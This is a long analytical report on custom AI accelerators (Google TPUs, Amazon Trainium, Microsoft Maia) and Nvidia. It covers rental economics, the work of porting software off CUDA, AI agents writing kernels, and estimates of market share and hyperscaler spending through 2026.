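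Outside buyers of TPUs also get only part of the saving. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* calculated that, in the September tests, an outside buyer got 50% more tokens per dollar from a TPU v7 than from a B200 when serving many users at once. Google got 77% more because it paid less for the same chip. It could therefore cut prices for outsiders if it had to, to compete with Nvidia.

Anthropic probably received better terms than most customers, because it ordered on a huge scale and could help Google improve its hardware and software. Patel and colleagues described its estimated rent as near the bottom of the range they had heard. A smaller customer renting an older TPU could save nothing. AIgazine reported tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which a million tokens from the model Llama 3.3 70B cost $5.13 on a rented TPU v6e and $1.06 on an Nvidia H100. The TPU rented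 for $2.70 an hour, and Google had paid Broadcom about $4,100 for each chip, so about 63 days of continuous rental would have covered the purchase price, though not the server, electricity or building.

Businesses that buy access to a model usually pay per token, so they benefit from cheaper chips only if the developer or the cloud company lowers that price. Anthropic cut the price of its most capable model by about 67% when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Patel and colleagues linked the cut to cheaper computing on TPUs, but a more efficient model or stronger competition could also explain it.

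## How hard was it to move AI work off Nvidia's software?

In early 2026, getting a large model to run well on a non-Nvidia chip could take skilled engineers up to a year. The expense was small for a company that ran a few models on hundreds of thousands of chips, but most small cloud customers would have spent more on the work than they could save. Later in 2026, AI coding agents cut some of this work to days, though the most striking example involved AMD's GPUs, not a cloud company's own chip.

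### The layers between a model and a chip

A developer usually describes a model in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building neural networks. The most widely used is PyTorch, which Meta created, and Google's is JAX. A line of PyTorch can multiply a layer's inputs by its weights without specifying which chip will run it. A compiler then translates the code into instructions for a particular chip and merges steps where it can to reduce memory traffic.

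A kernel is the program that performs one of these steps on the chip. Compilers can generate kernels, but engineers write the most important ones by hand. A good attention kernel, for example, splits the calculation into blocks that fit in on-chip memory, which avoids many slow reads from and writes to HBM. The best block size depends on the chip's memory and the layout of its arithmetic units, so engineers must rework the kernel for each new kind of chip.

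When a model runs on several chips, a communication library passes partial results between them. Nvidia's is called NCCL. SemiAnalysis' *AMD 2.0* found in 2025 that AMD's equivalent had improved but was still falling further behind because Nvidia kept adding features.

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes a programming language, a compiler and large collections of tuned kernels, and PyTorch relies on CUDA when it runs on an Nvidia chip. TPUs, Trainium and Maia can't run CUDA code, so each needs its own version of these tools.

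| Chip | Main framework route in early 2026 | Compiler | Kernel languages | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | PyTorch or JAX | Several, which rely on CUDA | CUDA, Triton | NCCL |
| TPU | JAX, or PyTorch through PyTorch/XLA | XLA | Pallas | Part of XLA |
| Trainium | PyTorch through PyTorch/XLA | Neuron | NKI | Part of Neuron |
| Maia 200 | PyTorch | Maia's own | Triton, NPL | MCCL |

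A developer whose model uses only standard PyTorch operations may have little to rewrite, because the chip's maker supplies the compiler, the communication library and the common kernels. But any kernels the developer wrote in CUDA need replacing. Engineers must then check that the model still gives the right answers and tune it until it runs fast enough to justify the move.

Tuning software for a chip is slow, even when the chip is Nvidia's. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention kernels reached only about 37% of the H100's peak speed a year after the chip's 2022 release and took another year to approach 85%. Attention then ran about 2.3 times as fast on the same chip. A custom chip has far fewer outside programmers working on it, so it could spend much of its useful life running well below its peak speed.

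Other chip makers have lost sales because of weak software. Tom's Hardware reports that immature software hampered Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator, which missed its targets. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Microsoft skipped two generations of AMD's AI chips after using the MI300X, partly because of poor software and partly because of unreliable memory.

### Google's route: JAX, XLA and TorchTPU

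TPUs were easiest to use for developers who already worked in JAX, because Google had built JAX and the XLA compiler to work together. PyTorch users had to use PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that worked with both TPUs and Trainium.

PyTorch/XLA changed how developers worked. PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, carrying out each operation as the program reaches it, so a developer can stop anywhere and inspect the results. PyTorch/XLA instead collected operations into blocks and compiled each block before running it, and developers had to mark in their code where each block ended. It also required every chip to run the same program, so developers had to find and remove small differences, such as the extra work one process often does to keep logs. In Hacker News' *TorchTPU* discussion, one researcher complained of undocumented behaviour and of training runs that silently hung after eight hours.

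Google announced a replacement, TorchTPU, in April 2026. It is meant to let developers run existing PyTorch programs on TPUs by changing the device name to "tpu", without touching the core logic (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*). It supports eager mode and lets different chips run slightly different code. Meta's director of PyTorch engineering presented the project alongside Google's engineers (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026, *TorchTPU*), so one of Nvidia's largest customers was publicly backing an easier way to use a rival chip. But TorchTPU was still in private testing in early September, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, so most PyTorch developers could not use it in early 2026.

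Inference was easier to move than training. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, can run a PyTorch model on TPUs through JAX without changes to the model's code. This helps customers who want to serve a popular open model, but not customers who want to train a model with a new design.

Some of the difficulty comes from the hardware. XLA may have to recompile a program when the length of the text or the number of requests changes, which happens constantly in inference, and Google was still working on this problem in April. Basile and colleagues also advise developers to design attention in blocks 128 or 256 numbers wide, instead of 64, to suit the TPU's grid. Developers must choose this width before training, so better software can't fully remove the disadvantage for an existing model.

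### Amazon's route: Neuron and NKI

Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, includes a kernel language called the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). NKI looks like Python but requires detailed knowledge of the chip. The programmer must divide data into blocks with a fixed dimension of 128 and explicitly move each block between HBM, a small on-chip store and the memory where the chip adds up results. CUDA instead organises work around groups of threads, so programmers cannot translate a CUDA kernel into NKI line by line.

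NKI was still in beta when Microsoft launched Maia 200. AWS (2026) declared it stable on 17 April and added a simulator that lets developers test kernels on an ordinary processor. In mid-2026, AWS added three standard kernels and 19 experimental ones to its free library, leaving customers fewer to write themselves.

Amazon also replaced PyTorch/XLA. Its new system, TorchNeuron, supports eager mode and PyTorch's usual tools for training on many chips. Chen and Patel tried it on Trainium3 in October 2026 and had a very good experience despite a few bugs, though a developer in early 2026 would have had a harder time. They preferred its tool for finding slow parts of a program to Nvidia's and AMD's, but judged the software as a whole "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

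### Microsoft's route: Triton, NPL and a simulator

Dighe and Levin describe three ways to program Maia 200 from PyTorch. Developers can use Microsoft's ready-made kernels, write their own in Triton, or use NPL, a low-level language that controls where data sits and when it moves. Triton is an open-source kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021, and its code can run on chips from several makers.

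Triton saves programmers a lot of work but gives them less control. Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024), describing the first Maia, report that an attention kernel takes hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in the chip's own low-level interface. Triton's compiler handles memory and timing, which programmers using the low-level interface have to write out step by step. Microsoft recommends NPL for getting close to Maia 200's peak speed, but NPL code will not run on a GPU.

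Triton makes it easier to leave Nvidia, but wider use of it doesn't necessarily hurt the company, because Triton also runs on Nvidia's GPUs and makes it easier to stay or return. Nvidia has connected Triton to a new CUDA format so that developers can use features of its newest chips without rewriting their Triton code.

Microsoft wrote and tested much of Maia's software on a simulator before it had the chip. It said AI models were running within days of the first packaged chips' arrival, which is fast, though a model can run correctly long before it runs efficiently. The kit for outside developers was only a preview at launch, so they had used Maia's software much less than Google's or Amazon's.

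### Why size matters so much

The cost of moving a model depends mostly on its code, while the saving depends on how many chips the model uses. Suppose a move takes 20 engineers a year and costs $10 million, and the new chips cut the computing bill by 30%.

| Yearly computing bill | Yearly saving | Time to recover $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $300 million | 12 days |
| $100 million | $30 million | 4 months |
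| $1 million | $300,000 | 33 years |

A thousand customers who each spend $1 million a year bring in as much revenue as one that spends $1 billion, but they may have a thousand different programs. Even if moving each one cost only $1 million, the total would be $1 billion, or more than three years of the customers' combined savings. They would also have to repeat some of the work for new models and new chip generations.

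A cloud company's own services are easy to move off Nvidia's software because the company controls both the code and the choice of chip. A large AI developer such as Anthropic has similar advantages, and it also has engineers who can write kernels. Inference is easier to move than research, where the model's design keeps changing.

Even large companies can struggle to move old code off Nvidia's software. Meta uses GPUs from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own chips to lower costs and avoid depending on one supplier. But in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) present the company's long history of Nvidia-specific work as an obstacle to training on AMD's chips.

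### What three platforms cost Anthropic

Running Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs protects Anthropic against shortages and strengthens its position in price negotiations, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Anthropic can move a job between two kinds of chip only if its engineers have already prepared the model for both.

Sharing code between platforms can reduce the work. Lockwood, who keeps notes on Anthropic's systems, thinks the company uses JAX. If so, much of the code that defines Claude could be the same on every chip, but each chip would still need its own kernels and tests.

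InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The account gives a rare view of the remaining work.

| Fault | Where it arose | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different text length | Anthropic's routing system | 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
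| A wrong setting corrupted the output | TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1 for about four days, Sonnet 4 for about nine |
| The compiler produced faulty code for choosing tokens | XLA on TPUs | Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

The compiler fault shows how a small difference between chips can change a model's answers. Claude assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server then picks from the most probable ones. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, while XLA ran some steps in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token could be left out of the selection. When engineers corrected this mismatch, they exposed a separate bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

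Using only Nvidia's chips would have avoided the two TPU faults but not necessarily the routing error, and Nvidia's compilers have bugs too. Running on three platforms probably caused more trouble by making bugs harder to diagnose than by adding bugs. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic wants Claude to give equally good answers on every chip, so its engineers have to check each change to the system on all three platforms.

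Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. Anthropic evidently thought it was, since it announced the deal for up to a million TPUs five weeks after publishing its account on 17 September 2025.

### Can AI agents do the porting?

Language models have seen a great deal of CUDA code but very little NKI, so writing kernels for Trainium is a hard test of how well they handle unfamiliar chips. *NKI-Agent* (2026), by Tang, Huan and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 kernels, ranging from single operations to whole parts of a model. With one attempt at each kernel and no tools, it wrote nine correctly, or 6%.

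The researchers then let Claude compile each kernel, run it on a first-generation Trainium chip and compare the output with PyTorch's. With up to ten rounds of corrections, it got 116 right, or 77.3%, including 37 of the 50 hardest. In one example, an agent called a multiplication function that NKI doesn't have, saw the compiler's error and switched to the right one. The tools may not explain the whole improvement, because Tang and colleagues also credit better instructions about the shape of the data for much of the gain on hard tasks. They tested only whether the kernels were correct, and a correct kernel can still be too slow to use.

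AccelOpt, a system that Zhang and colleagues built at Stanford, Amazon and Toronto, speeds up kernels that already work. One agent plans a change to a kernel, another writes several versions, and the system tests them and keeps the fastest for the next round. A third agent records what worked. On 14 kernels, AccelOpt raised average speed from 49% to 61% of the peak on the first Trainium and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. Recording past lessons mainly saved money, since the system found kernels about as fast without them if it tried enough versions.

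These results, from November 2025, were among the best evidence in early 2026. They suggested that agents could improve Trainium code, but not that a customer could move a whole model without experts. Even in November 2026, UCLA researchers who used an agent to speed up a Trainium kernel gave it constraints based on experts' knowledge, according to *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026).

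The boldest claim, reported in Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026), is that Claude wrote almost all the kernels for an AMD chip and cut work that used to take up to 12 months to about three days. Anthropic made the claim to prospective investors before its share sale, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), and it covered only prompt processing for one model, to a usable level of performance. This was probably the same work that Anthropic's Tom Brown had described in July. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, he said that one engineer had connected Claude to an AMD rack and told it to get the machine running.

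Three days is still a remarkable result, but it may not carry over to custom chips. AMD's GPUs work much more like Nvidia's than TPUs or Trainium do, and Shan and colleagues point out that AMD publishes the code of its compiler and most of its kernels, which agents can study. Agents also need chips to test their code on. One engineer can run dozens of agents at once, and AMD's engineers complained of a shortage of test machines. Amazon and Google make their own chips and can set some aside for testing, but a small customer would have to rent them.

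Agents can also improve Nvidia's software. Tang and colleagues cite CUDA-Agent, a system whose kernels ran faster than those from PyTorch's compiler in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on task difficulty. Cheaper programming makes it easier to start using a custom chip, but it doesn't guarantee that the chip's software will catch up with CUDA.

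## What share of the AI chip market did custom chips hold?

Google's and Amazon's custom chips provided about 27% of the AI computing power that five large chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia's GPUs provided about 65%. Custom chips accounted for only about 10% of the spending, because they cost their owners so little. Published figures for Nvidia's share ranged from about 65% to 90%, mainly because some people counted computing power and others counted chips, servers or revenue. Some also left out chips that a company makes for itself and never sells.

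### The last quarter of 2025

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI's chip sales database, which first appeared on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The chart site Voronoi gives the totals for the full quarter.

| Maker | H100-equivalents | Share | Rough 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 2.5–3.5 million |
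| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 0.7–1.3 million |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 150,000–320,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | Not published |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 110,000–160,000 |

These totals are consistent with the table that Epoch AI had published by 28 January 2026, when its data for the quarter ran only to 26 October for Nvidia and 2 November for Google. If both companies had kept shipping at the same rate, Nvidia would have reached 2.56 million and Google about 850,000. Shipments would have had to speed up by about 15% to reach the final totals, which is modest for such a fast-growing market. Huawei's figure matches the one in the table. Amazon's equals about 328,000 Trainium2 chips, or half of the 650,000 that Epoch now estimates for the second half of 2025.

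Epoch publishes a 90% range for most chips in each quarter. The ranges in the table apply the percentages from Epoch's October data to the full quarter, except for AMD's range, which uses percentages from the third quarter. If the errors for different makers are independent, Nvidia's share was probably between 59% and 71%. Epoch is least confident about Amazon.

Some possible errors fall outside those ranges. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing its revenue by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the result with Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's model gives only 2.54 million. If the model was too low by the same proportion for the rest of the year, Nvidia's share in the last quarter was about 69%.

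The database also leaves out several custom chips, so it overstates Nvidia's share. The most important omission is probably Trainium3. If all 180,000 Trainium3s that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2025 had reached Amazon in the last quarter, Amazon's total would have doubled and the custom-chip share would have been about 30%. That is an upper limit, since the chip was just starting to ship.

Epoch does not count Microsoft's Maia either, but this hardly matters for 2025 because Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026. Meta said in March that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch thinks chips from all the makers it leaves out provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If those makers had supplied a full 10% of the quarter's shipments, Nvidia's share would have been 59%.

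### Computing power and spending

The example below shows the gap between Nvidia's share of computing power and its share of spending. For simplicity, it includes only Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and uses the estimated prices per H100-equivalent for the B300, TPU v7 and Trainium2.

| Maker | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power | Price per H100-equivalent | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
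| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 71% | $17,000 | $50.3 billion | 89% |
| Google | 0.98 million | 23% | $5,200 | $5.1 billion | 9% |
| Amazon | 0.22 million | 5% | $6,000 | $1.3 billion | 2% |

If Nvidia has a share $s$ of the computing power and charges $r$ times as much for each unit of it as custom chips cost, its share of spending is

$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)}$$

Here $s$ is 0.71 and $r$ is about 3.2, so Nvidia's share of spending is 89%. If Nvidia charged no more per unit than custom chips cost, $r$ would be 1 and its share would fall to 71%, even though it shipped the same number of chips. Nvidia can therefore have a very high share of revenue even when many custom chips are shipped, and for the same shipments, cheaper custom chips raise that share.

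The price gap also means that small shifts in spending produce large shifts in computing power. If customers had moved $5 billion of that quarter's spending from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, Nvidia's share of spending would have fallen from 89% to 80%, and its share of computing power from 71% to 55%. This is because $5 billion buys about 290,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's chips or 960,000 of TPUs.

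The example prices every Nvidia chip as a B300 and every TPU as a TPU v7, although both companies were still shipping older models. Using Epoch's price for each model and the mix of models shipped in October changes Nvidia's share of spending by less than one percentage point.

Reported revenue gives a similar answer without estimates of GPU or TPU numbers. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, including a little software and cloud revenue. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in Broadcom's financial year, which ended in early November. This assumes that 65% of Broadcom's $20 billion of AI revenue came from custom chips, and that Google accounted for about 90% of that. Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, worth $4.4 billion at $4,000 each. On these figures Nvidia took 87% of the total,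 and its true share was higher because the comparison includes only nine months of its sales.

For Google, the spending figure is more reliable than the computing figure. Epoch estimates what Google spent, then divides by the price of a TPU, so an error in the price changes the estimated number of chips but not the spending. One research firm put the price of a TPU v7 at $8,000, whereas Epoch uses about $12,000. At the lower price, the same money would have bought about 50% more chips.

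Nvidia's share was smaller when measured by the number of chips. In the third quarter of 2025, the latest for which Epoch's January table covers all of Nvidia's and Google's shipments, Nvidia shipped 1.03 million accelerators and Google 780,000. Amazon received roughly 325,000. Nvidia accounted for 48% of the three companies' chips, 70% of their computing power and 89% of the spending. Most of the TPUs shipped that quarter were TPU v6es, which have a slightly lower peak speed than an H100, while most of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, with two and a half times the peak speed of an H100.

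### Why published figures reached 90%

The share depends as much on which companies are counted as on the unit used. All the figures below except the chip count use the same estimates for the last quarter of 2025.

| What is counted | Companies included | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (third quarter) | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | 48% |
| Computing power | All five | 65.5% |
| Computing power | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | 71% |
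| Spending | All five | 80% |
| Spending | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | 89% |
| Computing power | Merchant chips only: Nvidia, AMD, Huawei | 89% |
| Spending | Nvidia and AMD | 96% |

Two different calculations give 89%, one measuring money across all AI chips, including custom ones, and the other measuring computing power without custom chips. Readers therefore can't tell from the claim that Nvidia has "90% of the market" whether TPUs are included. A market share limited to merchant chips is useful for comparing Nvidia with AMD, but it can't show whether custom chips are replacing Nvidia's, because a hyperscaler that switches from GPUs to its own chips drops out of the market being measured.

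The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, puts Nvidia's share of data-centre accelerators at 80% to 92%. That range probably excludes custom chips, because the guide gives it when describing the merchant GPU market and treats custom chips as a separate layer. The 80% figure in Altium's *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%* matches Nvidia's share of spending among all five companies, though this may be a coincidence.

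In May 2026 Tom's Hardware put Nvidia at about 70% of the AI chip market without specifying the unit. That figure is close to Nvidia's share of computing power among the three companies and to a forecast that 69.7% of AI servers would use GPUs. The forecast includes AMD's GPUs, so Nvidia's own share would be lower.

Server counts also depend on definitions. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the research firm IDC, put servers with custom chips in a category called "other accelerated", together with servers that use reprogrammable chips. IDC counts a server as having no accelerator if the user adds one later. Servers that a hyperscaler buys and then fits with its own chips could therefore be missing from IDC's total for accelerated servers.

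### Did Nvidia's share fall?

In one chart of Epoch's data, Nvidia's cumulative share falls from 100% in 2022 to about 65% by the end of 2025. At least part of that fall comes from when Epoch started counting other companies. For most of 2022, it counted only Nvidia. Google was already using TPUs but enters the data only at the end of that year, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter in 2024.

Adding companies to Epoch's January table has the clearest effect in the first quarter of 2024, when the last three enter. Nvidia's share of computing power drops from 84% in the previous quarter to 62%. If we compare only Nvidia and Google in both quarters, it drops from 84% to 82%, so about 20 of the 22 percentage points come from adding companies. Epoch AI starts its comparison of chip owners in 2024 because its records of TPUs do not go back far enough.

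A fair comparison needs the same companies throughout, which is possible from 2024.

| Maker | 2024, H100-equivalents | Share | 2025, H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.32 million | 64% | 8.93 million | 65% |
| Google | 0.73 million | 14% | 2.84 million | 21% |
| AMD | 0.55 million | 11% | 0.69 million | 5% |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 8% | 0.74 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.18 million | 3% | 0.53 million | 4% |

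The table uses Epoch's January figures for the first seven quarters and its later, lower estimates for Trainium2. Nvidia's share was almost the same in both years, while the total grew more than two and a half times. Google's TPUs gained about 7 percentage points, mainly from Nvidia's smaller competitors, as AMD lost more than 5 points and Amazon about 2. AMD's sales, measured in computing power, grew by about 27%, far more slowly than the market.

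Amazon's 2024 figure is the least reliable in the table because it uses the highest estimate of the number of older Amazon chips, one million. With the lowest estimate, 200,000, Nvidia's share would have been 66% in 2024 and would have fallen by about one point in 2025. A change that small, up or down, is well within the margin of error.

Nvidia lost ground to Google. It supplied 85% of the two companies' combined computing power in 2023, 82% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. With Amazon included, Nvidia's share fell from 75% in 2024 to 71% in 2025. Custom chips were therefore gaining on Nvidia before Microsoft launched Maia 200, and Nvidia kept its share of the whole market because AMD lost share.

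Revisions to the data can be larger than these changes, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large ones in early 2026. In January, Epoch raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, mostly because experts said Google moves to each new generation faster than Epoch had assumed. In March, Epoch adopted Amazon's lower count of Trainium2 chips, which alone raises Nvidia's share for the third quarter of 2025 from 61% to 64%. Anyone who compared figures published in February and April 2026 could have mistaken this correction for a recovery by Nvidia.

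### TrendForce's forecast for 2026

Six days before Microsoft launched Maia 200, the research firm TrendForce predicted that custom chips would keep gaining share. In *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), it forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped that year, the highest share since 2023, and servers with GPUs 69.7%. It expected Google and Meta to drive much of the increase.

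Press reports often add that custom chips would grow by 44.6% in 2026 and merchant GPUs by 16.1%. Tom's Hardware gives these rates next to the 27.8% share, but TrendForce's announcement does not include them, and they don't fit its forecast for the whole market. Suppose companies ship 100 AI servers in 2026, of which 27.8 have custom chips and 69.7 have GPUs. Dividing by the growth rates gives the numbers for 2025:

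$$\frac{27.8}{1.446} \approx 19.2 \qquad \frac{69.7}{1.161} \approx 60.0$$

The two groups together would then have grown by 23%, from 79.2 to 97.5, whereas TrendForce expected growth of more than 28%. The growth rates fit better with its earlier forecast, from October 2025, that AI server shipments would grow by more than 20% in 2026 (TrendForce, 2025). The rates may therefore come from around that time, or they may be for individual chips instead of servers.

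The mismatch makes little difference to the custom-chip share. If servers with custom chips grow by 44.6% to reach 27.8% of the total, they started from about 24% or 25% in 2025 under either forecast for the whole market, a gain of three or four percentage points in a year. Their growth rate is nearly three times that of GPU servers, but they started from a much lower base. If both rates continued unchanged, custom-chip servers would take about four more years to equal GPU servers in number.

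TrendForce's share for custom chips is similar to Epoch's 27%, partly by coincidence. TrendForce counts servers, including those with Meta's chips and possibly many with smaller GPUs that Epoch leaves out. The number of chips per server also varies, from eight GPUs in a typical older Nvidia server to 16 Trainium2s in one of Amazon's. A server count also doesn't reflect how much more powerful and expensive servers are becoming. TrendForce estimated that AI server shipments rose by about 24% in 2025 while their value rose by almost 48%, which implies that the average server cost about a fifth more than the year before.

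### Nvidia's share of inference chips

The Information, a technology news site, estimated that Nvidia's share of inference chips rose from 66% to 74% in a year. This estimate and TrendForce's forecast could both be right, though they appear to conflict because inference is the work for which hyperscalers most want their own chips. TrendForce's forecast covers servers for every kind of AI work, and Nvidia and custom chips can both gain share if a third group loses it, as AMD did in 2025.

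Nvidia's share of inference could also rise without anyone buying its chips for that purpose, because AI developers often move their older GPUs to inference when they buy new ones for training. Many chips also do both training and inference, as Anthropic's Trainium2s did. An estimate of inference chips alone therefore depends on assumptions about how each owner divides its chips between the two, which few owners disclose.

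For these reasons, the rise to 74% is poor evidence that Nvidia was winning sales back from custom chips. Epoch's figures for all AI work, which do not depend on those assumptions, changed by only about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025.

### The 2026 quarters

TSMC allocated 60% of its packaging capacity to Nvidia and 15% to Broadcom and its customers. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD received about 11%. Nvidia had about four times as much capacity as Google, Meta and Broadcom's other customers combined. This allocation left room for custom chips to grow quickly in 2026, but not to overtake Nvidia that year.

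Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips.

Epoch also estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 7.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 9 million in the third.

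| Quarter | TPUs, H100-equivalents | All makers | TPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 0.98 million | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | About 1 million | 7.1 million (trend) | 14% |
| Q3 2026 | 2 million | 9 million (trend) | 22% |

On these rough figures, Google lost share in the first half of 2026 and regained it in the third quarter. The main uncertainty is the market total, which is estimated from a trend instead of counted. If the market had only doubled each year, the TPU share in the third quarter would have been about 26%. The table also excludes any TPUs that MediaTek supplied.

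The timing of new chips may also have exaggerated Google's gain in market share in the third quarter. Broadcom had just begun shipping Google's TPU 8i, while Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

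## Were the large cloud companies buying fewer Nvidia chips?

No, hyperscalers spent about 71% more with Nvidia in the quarter to October 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Even Google, which got about three-quarters of its AI computing power from TPUs, probably spent more on Nvidia's hardware in 2025 than in 2024. Google and Amazon would have wanted many more GPUs without their own chips, but Nvidia might not have been able to supply them because it was already selling nearly all the new chips it could make.

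### How far each company had moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million, and Nvidia's GPUs provided most of the rest. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle got most of their computing power from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the five companies together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

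These totals include chips from earlier years, so purchases in 2025 alone give a better idea of where each company was heading. The table multiplies Epoch AI's estimate of each buyer's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the 8.93 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia shipped that year. It doesn't adjust for hyperscalers' discounts; doing so would raise their numbers by 3% to 6%.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Nvidia chips, H100-equivalents | Own chips, H100-equivalents | Own chips as a share of the two |
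|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 1.9 million | Very few | Close to 0% |
| Meta | 13% | 1.2 million | No estimate, probably few | Low |
| Amazon | 9% | 0.8 million | 0.74 million | 48% |
| Google | 9% | 0.8 million | 2.84 million | 78% |
| Oracle | 7–8% | 0.7 million | None known | 0% |

Microsoft and Meta relied almost entirely on AI chips from other companies, and were AMD's largest AI chip customers. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, and Microsoft about 30%. If they bought the same shares of all AMD's AI chips in 2025, AMD would have supplied Meta with about 350,000 H100-equivalents and Microsoft with about 200,000. Epoch AI treats those shares as high estimates.

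Nvidia supplied almost all of the AI chips that Amazon did not design itself. Epoch AI knows of no large purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon or Google. Amazon and Google both considered offering AMD's chips to cloud customers but decided against it because demand was weak.

The figures for Google and Amazon are the least certain in the table. Large cloud companies rarely disclose what they buy from Nvidia, and analysts' estimates of each company's share mostly date from 2024 or early 2025. Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue in 2025, which is more than those estimates add up to. Epoch AI therefore added about two percentage points each to Google's and Amazon's shares, though Oracle or Microsoft could account for more of the difference. It also gives Google and Amazon equal shares, although one may have bought much more than the other.

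Judging from press reports, the large cloud companies probably did not cut their Nvidia purchases by much. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. The companies cancelled or delayed some of these orders because the racks overheated, but they presumably bought other Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either Google or Amazon.

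Spending would not have fallen even at a 5% share. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* gives data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion for the year to January 2026, up from $115.2 billion the year before. Google's spending, about $9 billion at its earlier 8% share, would have risen to about $17 billion if its share grew to 9% and to nearly $10 billion if its share fell to 5%. The same applies to Amazon.

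At a 9% share, Google and Amazon both spent more on Nvidia's hardware than on their own chips. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, and Amazon spent about $4.4 billion on Trainium2 chips. At a 5% share, Google would have spent more on TPUs, but Amazon would still have spent twice as much on Nvidia's hardware as on Trainium2. The comparison slightly favours Nvidia because its revenue includes networking equipment.

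### Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers and to everyone else

NVIDIA (2025) announced record results for the quarter to October 2025, with data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion. That revenue rose to $62.3 billion in the next quarter and, according to NVIDIA, had reached $107.6 billion by the quarter to October 2026.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's filing, divides the $107.6 billion into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other data-centre customers. The earlier quarters in the table come from figures that NVIDIA restated in August 2026.

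| Quarter to | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 57% |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
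| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

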